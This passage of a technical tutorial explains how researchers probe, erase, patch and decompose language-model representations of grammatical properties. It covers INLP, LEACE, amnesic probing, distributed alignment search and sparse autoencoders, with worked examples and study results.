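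However, the comparison may favour ranking by the difference of means, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The ranking therefore selects the neurons that move furthest. It also caused more unintended changes to the output than the other rankings, which suggests that many of its neurons serve other purposes too.

Setting neurons to zero was much less effective than shifting them. In layer 2, zeroing about 400 neurons usually left the output unchanged. For Spanish gender in that layer, shifting 50 neurons changed the gender of 37% of the words, while zeroing 50 changed none. So if zeroing a few neurons fails to remove a property, that is poor evidence that the network doesn't use them.

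### Directions depend on the labels and the data

All these methods except dictionary learning start from labelled examples, and the directions they find can reflect any correlation in those examples. Number and animacy were correlated in the two-neuron network, and a linear probe could separate them only because the data included the exceptions "keys" and "dog". Without such exceptions, every plural noun would be (1, 1) and every singular noun (0, 0). The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would then be equally accurate, although the second set depends only on animacy. The ridge penalty would favour (0.5, 0.5) because those weights are the smallest, regardless of how the network stores number.

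More data of the same kind would not help. Researchers have to add examples that break the correlation between the two properties, and they can only do this for correlations they think of. The structural probe's bias towards short links may be an example of the same problem, since its training data contain so many links between neighbouring words.

Even directions that work equally well in one place can behave differently elsewhere. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for the plane in which Mistral 7B represents the days of the week. They found one plane by training a probe on labelled days at layer 8, and another by grouping similar features from an unsupervised dictionary. They used each plane to replace one day with another while the model answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They subtracted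 the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a negative number means the edit worked.

| Plane found at layer 8 | Edit at layer 8 | Edit at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| with labelled days | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| from dictionary features | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The labelled plane worked slightly better at layer 8 but had no effect two layers earlier. Testing a direction in neighbouring layers therefore helps check whether it depends on details of the layer where the researcher found it. The comparison covers only one property in one model, so it does not show that dictionary features are generally more robust.

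### Properties that need several dimensions

A search for a single direction can also fail because the property does not fit on a line. On a line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are as far apart as possible, even though Sunday comes just before Monday. A circle puts them next to each other. If the days are numbered $\alpha = 0$ to $6$, their positions are

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

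Two coordinates may describe two separate properties rather than one two-dimensional property. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog of the second. The circle of days is neither, since each coordinate restricts the possible values of the other.

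Parts of speech may be more like dog breeds, since a word normally has only one in a given sentence. If so, the subspace of up to ten dimensions that Hernandez and Andreas found could be a collection of one-dimensional features. Finding a subspace with several dimensions is therefore not enough to refute the view that a network stores properties as single directions.

The evidence that the circle matters is stronger for days of the week. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues changed the day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire vector. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months but got almost all the questions about them wrong, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate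 with it.

It is less clear whether positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found that clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

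Gupta and colleagues also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the vector for the day up to halfway towards that of a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the vector equally far along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the model represents the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle, not as a continuous scale.

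Neither study tested grammatical properties, so it is unknown whether any of them require a similar arrangement. The results still suggest caution when editing them. For example, a point halfway between the averages for two grammatical cases may not correspond to anything the network ever represents, even if both averages lie in the right subspace.

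## Testing whether the network uses what was found

Suppose a researcher has found a direction at "cabinet" from which a probe can read the number of "keys". Comparing the probe's results with the network's behaviour gives a first indication of whether the network uses this direction to choose between "is" and "are", but interventions provide stronger evidence.

### Properties that a task does not need

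Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which one grammatical property was the same in every example. The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For one dataset, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose among the three answers. They built similar datasets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of unfiltered pairs.

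The table gives the accuracy of their probes on an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Network trained on unfiltered pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The difference never exceeded 2.6 percentage points in any of the four types of network studied. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started from random values, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in networks trained on the full dataset. Even then, holding tense constant made almost no difference.

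An artificial task gave a similar result. The task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings contained a "c" at a random later position. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Shrinking the network made the "c" harder to detect without lowering accuracy on the task, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

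Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers. A language model also differs from their networks in that almost any grammatical property helps to predict some word in some sentence. The useful question is therefore whether the model uses a property at a particular place for a particular prediction.

### Do better probes mean better grammar?

If probes recovered the syntax that models use, models with more accurate syntax probes should also do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67,000 minimal pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

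They trained three syntax probes on each model. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the orthogonal structural probe, replaces the matrix $B$ with a rotation followed by a rescaling of each axis. The third predicts each word's head. They also subtracted the layer-0 vector from every representation to reduce the influence of the words' meanings.

A model with richer representations might do well on both probes and grammar tests without any direct link between the two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that has little to do with syntax. It predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. They then fitted a line to the results of the 32 models:

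$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

Here $y$ is a model's accuracy on BLiMP and $x$ is its probe's score on the grammatical sentences. Adjusted $R^2$ is roughly the share of the variation in $y$ that $x$ accounts for, and it can fall slightly below zero when $x$ does not help predict $y$.

| Probe | Adjusted $R^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.035 | 0.157 |
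| Head word | −0.033 | 0.998 |

None of the overall relations was statistically significant. On subject-verb agreement alone, models with better probe scores did slightly worse, though this could easily be chance. Among individual phenomena, the two probes significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, as in "Mary hurt herself", with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for the orthogonal one. But the control probe also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

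Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences from four of the hardest test suites. Two covered subject-verb agreement and two filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" and "open" in "what did the guard open?" For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the critical edge, such as the link between subject and verb, and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the four suites, the two outcomes matched in only 40–60% of cases for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 suites had at least five models whose trees were significantly better on the pairs they got right.

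A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar, but models may still use what the probes find. If all 32 models used syntax trees equally well, their probe scores could not explain the remaining differences in behaviour. The structural probe also makes its own mistakes, especially when an attractor stands between subject and verb. However, Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the ease of extracting a property, measured by description length, correlated with predictions consistent with that property.

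### Between the probe and the answer

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, placed a third measurement between probing and behaviour. They studied control, the rule that determines who is supposed to leave in "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). Picking the nearest noun works for "told" but fails for "promised". Their 48 items were in English, Chinese and German, and each offered the same two candidates to all three measurements:

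- Behaviour is the model's accuracy when it answers a question or chooses a paraphrase.
- The output-layer readout takes the vector from an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final vector into word scores.
- The probe is a linear classifier trained on the vectors of the two candidates, the verb, or a combination of these.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracies were 0.573 for behaviour, 0.688 for the readout and 0.812 for the probe. All seven models in the main comparison showed this order overall, with some ties. Qwen3-14B, the largest, reached 0.792, 0.792 and 1.000. Most of its errors were on "promised" sentences. It answered 58% of paraphrase questions about these sentences correctly, although a probe identified the correct person every time.

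Some of the gap comes from how Lu and colleagues calculated the scores. The readout and probe scores are each the best result from any layer, while the behaviour score is an average over two kinds of question. With only 48 items, choosing the best of many layers can raise a score noticeably. Testing the probes on main verbs left out of training revealed another problem. In the six smaller models, including Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' success on the "promised" type depended on recognising particular verbs. Only the probe on Qwen3-14B generalised to new verbs, so that model provides the best evidence for information that is present but poorly used.

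### Removing a direction

A more direct test is to erase the property and see whether the network's predictions get worse. The simplest way is the projection that Acevedo and colleagues used to remove centroids from sentence vectors. For a direction $u$ of length 1, their formula becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If $h = (3, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reading along $u$ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from $h$ leaves (1.44, −1.08). The reading along $u$ is now 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0, so any later step that depends only on this direction receives no information from it.

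One projection is often not enough. As *Null It Out* (2020) explains, a second probe can often still predict the property from some other direction. The paper's solution is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its directions, trains another probe on what remains, and so on. The result is a product of projections:

$$P = P_{N(W_m)} \cdots P_{N(W_1)} P_{N(W_0)}$$

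where $W_i$ contains the weights of probe $i$ and $P_{N(W_i)}$ removes everything that this probe can read. The process stops when a new probe can do no better than always guessing the most common label.

INLP can easily remove too much. In the earlier network with one neuron for number and one for animacy, the first probe uses only the number neuron, so INLP sets that neuron to zero. But most plural nouns in the data were animate, so a second probe can predict number from animacy with 80% accuracy, and INLP sets the animacy neuron to zero as well. This erases the whole representation, although only one neuron encoded number.

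### Making the averages equal

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this repetition. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the vectors are useless to a linear classifier, in the sense that it cannot reduce its loss below what constant predictions would achieve, exactly when every class has the same average vector. This holds for all convex loss functions, which include the usual ones. The method then makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average:

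$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all vectors, and $W$ rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For two classes, this removes at most one direction.

In the example with two neurons, the formula simplifies to subtracting (0.5, 0.3) from every plural noun and adding it to every singular one.

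| Noun | Number of such nouns | Original | After INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 4 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| keys | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| dog | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| cabinet | 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

Plural and singular nouns now both average (0.5, 0.5). Animacy is still easy to read from the second entry, which is above 0.5 for animals and below 0.5 for things.

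The guarantee has limits. Among the animals, the second entry is still 0.7 for plural nouns and 1.3 for singular ones, so a linear probe trained only on animals would recover number perfectly. A nonlinear probe could recover it for all the nouns. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's guarantee for the data as a whole with a stricter condition that must hold within each class of the main task. The theorem also concerns loss rather than accuracy, so a hand-set threshold of 0.5 on the second entry still classifies number correctly for eight of the ten nouns.

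Mean projection is a simpler alternative that removes the difference of means with an ordinary projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that, in experiments on gender in word embeddings, one such projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each property from the final layer and measured how often BERT still produced the right word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, and BERT was right 94% of the time before any erasure.

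The experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, since any large change to the vectors could harm prediction. The second supplied the correct labels as extra input and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovered, the missing labels were enough to explain the damage.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | After removing random directions | After giving the labels back |
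|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes could detect the beginnings and ends of phrases with over 80% accuracy, but erasing this information did not harm prediction. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the effect of erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

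The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it looks, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, leaving only 30 to predict words from. Removing random dimensions was almost as harmful.

When BERT had to predict a masked word from context, part-of-speech information mattered mostly for function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing the part of speech helps more with determiners because there are very few of them, while there are thousands of nouns.

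The layer where erasure did the most harm also depended on whether the word was masked. Erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11 when the word was visible, but around layer 3 and at layer 12 when it was masked. Ordinary probes could easily decode parts of speech from every layer when the word was visible.

### The same experiment with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with all three erasure methods. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly after each erasure and, in brackets, the percentage after erasing the same number of random directions. Without erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% correctly.

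| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In two of the three cases with INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. But the comparison was hardly fair. For dependency labels, INLP removed 779 directions, and 779 random directions cover the entire 768-dimensional space. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them leaves a little of the vector intact.

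Mean projection and LEACE needed at most 45 directions, and removing that many random directions had almost no effect. Their results therefore support the claim that BERT uses parts of speech and dependency labels to predict words. But the effect is far smaller than it appeared with INLP. For dependency labels, the drop is 7 to 15 points instead of 85.

*LEACE* also compares its method with INLP layer by layer in BERT. Erasing parts of speech lowered the rank of the representations by 17 with LEACE and by 360 with INLP. The greatest harm occurred at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with INLP. Elazar and colleagues had also found the greatest harm at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random removal from their INLP results. This suggests that the peak at layer 6 came from general damage.

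### Erasing something the network never used

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the property being erased. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other. In ordinary data, contradictions often contain words such as "not" or "nobody", and a classifier may learn to rely on them. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs on a subset in which negation could not help, so erasing negation should have had no effect on it.

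INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier depended more on the erased property after some rounds of INLP than it had at the start, because a slanted projection mixes the property with the features the classifier uses.

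Their theoretical result explains why the probes cause the problem. Even if the property's own features allow perfect accuracy, a probe that maximises its margin (the distance between the classes and the dividing line) will also use correlated features if they help separate the hardest examples. Removing the probe's direction then removes part of the correlated features too.

Kumar and colleagues expect the same failure from any removal method based on probes. LEACE and mean projection don't train a probe, but they rely on labelled data. In the two-neuron example, LEACE changed the animacy neuron as well as the number neuron. Balanced data would have prevented this. It therefore makes sense to test an erasure method first on a classifier known not to use the property.

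### Erasing from every layer of a generative model

INLP does so much damage that researchers could only apply it to one layer at a time, and later layers can then rebuild some of the erased information. LEACE can erase a property from all layers. The procedure, called concept scrubbing, erases the property at the first layer, passes the edited vectors to the next layer, and fits a new eraser to the vectors that arrive there.

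*LEACE* reports the results of erasing part-of-speech information from seven generative models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. The other six models also got much worse. An older erasure method raised the error in LLaMA 7B to 3.24 bits, so the apparent importance of parts of speech again depended on the method.

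These figures don't measure the importance of parts of speech very precisely. Scrubbing raised the error in Pythia 6.9B to 3.57 bits, while predicting words from their frequency alone gives an error of 2.66 bits for the Pythia models. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so the edits must also have pushed the network into states it cannot process properly.

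### Swapping one value for another

Erasure can only show that the network's predictions get worse, and many kinds of damage can make them worse. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a more specific hypothesis. The researcher runs the network on two sentences and copies part of a representation from one run into the other.

In the running example, the base sentence is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source sentence is "The key to the cabinet". The researcher runs the source sentence and saves the vector at "cabinet" at some layer, then runs the base sentence with the saved vector in place of its own at the same position and layer. If this vector carries the grammatical number that the network uses, the network should now prefer "is" to "are", a change that random damage is unlikely to cause.

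Swapping the whole vector tests a layer and a token position. To test a single direction, the researcher changes only the reading along it:

$$h' = h_b + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_b)\,u$$

where $h_b$ is the vector from the base sentence and $h_s$ the one from the source. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h_b = (3, 1)$ and $h_s = (1, -2)$, the readings are 2.6 and −1. The difference is −3.6, so the result is (3, 1) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, −1.88). Its reading along $u$ is −1, like the source's, and everything perpendicular to $u$ still comes from the base.

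Swapping in vectors from a different run can show that a direction found by a probe is the wrong one to change. Lu and colleagues report that pushing vectors along the probe's direction did not change which person an instruction-tuned model chose. Copying in another run's vectors about ten layers later, however, raised accuracy on "promised" questions by 0.37.

### Learning the direction from the output

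Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training on swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first states what each swap should do if the hypothesis is correct, for example that inserting a singular value should produce "is". The network's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the direction, or the subspace, until the swaps have the predicted effects. For a subspace of $k$ dimensions, the edit is

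$$h' = h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

where the $k$ rows of $R$ are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Unlike a probe, DAS selects a direction by its effect on the network's output.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared the two approaches in *CausalGym*, a benchmark built from minimal pairs for agreement, filler-gap dependencies and other syntactic phenomena. They applied it to Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method had to supply one direction, and the score was the change in the odds between the two possible next words:

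$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the words that suit the base and the source, $p$ is the probability before the swap and $p'$ the probability after it. Suppose the probabilities of "are" and "is" are 0.6 and 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.4 after it. The odds shift by a factor of 6 × 2 = 12, which gives a score of about 2.5.

The directions DAS found had larger effects than those found by linear probes and the other methods, as expected, because DAS is trained to produce the kind of effect the benchmark measures. A weak effect from a probe's direction therefore does not rule out a strong effect from another direction in the same layer. Arora and colleagues also used DAS to follow the training of Pythia-1B, and found that the mechanisms for filler-gap dependencies and for negative polarity items (words like "ever", which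 need a context such as a negation) appeared in distinct stages rather than gradually.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a swap that changes the output as predicted may work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. In such cases, the direction used for the swap combines one part that correlates with the property but doesn't influence the output and another that could influence the output but is normally inactive.

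A network with three neurons can show the effect. The first neuron is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, but no later layer uses it. The second neuron is always 0. The third has the same values as the first, and the network uses it to choose the verb. The verb score is twice the second neuron plus the third, and a score of 1 produces "are" while 0 produces "is". A plural subject therefore gives (1, 0, 1) and a singular one gives (0, 0, 0). The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces the plural sentence's value with the singular sentence's value along different directions.

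| Direction | Vector after the swap | Verb score |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron | (0, 0, 1) | 1, "are" |
| second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1, "are" |
| third neuron | (1, 0, 0) | 0, "is" |
| first and second neurons equally | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0, "is" |

The last swap changes the verb without changing the third neuron. It carries the difference in the first neuron over to the second, which then cancels out the third. This direction is as good as the correct one if judged by the output alone. DAS is vulnerable to this problem because it searches for any direction that has the desired effect.

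One clue is that the second neuron is now −0.5, a value it never has in real sentences. Another test is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, here the first neuron, and repeat the swap. The effect disappears, whereas it would remain if the direction were just the third neuron.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, disputed the general conclusion in a 2024 reply. They showed that explanations most researchers would consider correct can also count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first point is easy to accept, because even a correct direction can have a part that later layers ignore when a network stores and reads a property along different directions.

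The reply does not change the arithmetic of the example, and it is unclear how often such cases occur in real language models. A convincing experiment should therefore check that the edited vectors stay within their normal range, that the direction works on new words and sentence types, and that the edit does not change unrelated predictions. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a direction can help control a model even if it is not part of the model's normal mechanism.

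### When a used property seems unused

The opposite error occurs when a network stores a property more than once. Suppose two neurons both store grammatical number, and the verb score is the larger of their two values. Setting either neuron to zero in a plural sentence has no effect, because the other is still 1. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

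Swaps can miss the same mechanism, depending on which sentence is the base. Putting the singular value into one neuron of a plural sentence changes nothing, but putting the plural value into one neuron of a singular sentence changes the verb to "are". Researchers should therefore run swaps in both directions, and edit several places at once if single edits have no effect.

BERT shows signs of such redundancy. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers while keeping the input words visible. Probes on later layers recovered most of the information, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP removes only information that a linear probe can extract, so later layers may have rebuilt the part-of-speech information from what remained in nonlinear form. An unchanged prediction after one edit therefore shows only that the network could make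 that prediction without that part of the representation, at that layer and on those sentences.

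## Learning a dictionary of features and checking its quality

Researchers choose a property before they train a probe or run distributed alignment search. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary without being given a property, so the dictionary's quality needs to be tested separately.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a representation $h$ into a list of activations $z$, one for each dictionary feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to approximate $h$:

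$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned constants. The activation rule $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero and allows no negative ones. The encoder has its own weights, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, because the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction that stores it.

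During training, the language model stays frozen and processes ordinary text, and the SAE learns to reconstruct the representations from one layer. The classic loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so the loss is lower when only a few features are active. Training usually also keeps every dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations and double the lengths of its directions, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser.

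### A worked example

Suppose the representation is $h = (2, 3)$ and the dictionary has four directions. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions and there are no constants. The SAE keeps only the largest activation.

| Direction | Reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88). The error is (−0.16, 0.12), and its squared length is 0.04, compared with 13 for $h$.

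The same vector has two exact reconstructions. The first two directions produce it with activations 2 and 3, and the last two with activations 3.6 and 0.2. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions always allows such alternatives. The sparsity requirement is meant to select the right reconstruction, but it can select a wrong one.

### Activation rules

The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and needs no L1 penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one.

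The older rule, ReLU, only sets negative readings to zero, so it needs the L1 penalty for sparsity. The penalty also makes the remaining activations too small. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and only the third feature active, the loss is $(3.6 - z)^2 + 0.04 + 0.4z$, which is lowest at $z = 3.4$, although $z = 3.6$ gives the best reconstruction.

JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage by learning a threshold for each feature. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly.

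### Layer, size, sparsity and text

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used typical settings to train SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of entries in a representation, and between 80 and 320 of them were active per token. Training on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

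The layer limits what an SAE can find, just as it limits what a probe can find. The training text matters too, because an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for a construction that rarely occurs in it.

The right sparsity is harder to choose, since nobody knows how many properties are active in a real representation. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic experiment in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of 128 known directions with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$.

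Researchers usually judge the result by explained variance, which is 1 minus the unexplained variance that Shen and colleagues measured for their encoding probe. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average representation scores 0.

### What a dictionary offers that a probe does not

An SAE is trained without labels, so it could reveal distinctions that nobody thought to label, like "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network. Researchers can also reuse the same dictionary to study different properties. Someone who has studied grammatical number and now wants to study tense can search the dictionary again, whereas with probing they would have to train a new probe.

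Each feature is also small enough to inspect and edit separately. The researcher can read the texts on which it is most active, or have a language model summarise them. To edit a feature, the researcher changes its activation and adds only the resulting difference to the representation:

$$h' = h + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$$

To switch off one feature, the researcher subtracts the feature's activation times its direction from $h$. Replacing $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the effects of that loss could be mistaken for effects of the edit.

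Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested such edits on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose features whose directions should raise the scores of closely related words, such as "trust" and "trusted", and compared each with a similar feature that had no such word group. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the chosen feature changed the score of its top word more. However, the chosen features were selected for a clear link to output words, and only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met the selection criteria.

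### A plural feature that misses "children"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined two ways a dictionary can divide a property. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. For example, a feature for words starting with "L" may become one for capital "L" and one for lower-case "l". Splitting is fairly harmless if the researcher finds all the specific features.

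Feature absorption is more troublesome because the general feature remains but has unexplained gaps. Suppose a network stores "plural" as (1, 0) and the identity of the word "children" as (0, 1). Most plural nouns are then (1, 0) in these two dimensions, and "children" is (1, 1). An SAE can represent "children" exactly in two ways:

| Solution | Active features on "children" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
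| separate features | "plural" at 1, "children" at 1 | 2λ |
| absorption | "children" at 1.41, with direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41λ |

Absorption gives a lower training loss. The "children" feature now includes the plural direction, and the encoder learns to keep the "plural" feature inactive on this word. A researcher who inspected the texts on which "plural" is most active would see only plural nouns and might never notice that "children" is missing. Switching off the "plural" feature would leave "children" plural. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) would still identify "children" as plural, since the representation itself has not changed.

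The plural example is invented, but Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with first letters in Gemma-2-2B. One feature at layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as similar to an "S" probe's direction as the first feature's was, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

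Absorption can arise whenever one property always implies another, as "children" implies "plural", and grammar has many such implications. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, so an inactive feature is poor evidence that a property is absent. They found more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over.

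### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the network's own features, training it again from different random weights should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that much of the dictionary changes. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0). The SAEs shared only 42% of their features in Pythia-160M (about 33,000 features per dictionary) and 30% in Llama 3 8B (131,000 per dictionary).

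Features without a counterpart could still be interpretable. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short linking words. By contrast, a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", appeared in both dictionaries with almost the same direction. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

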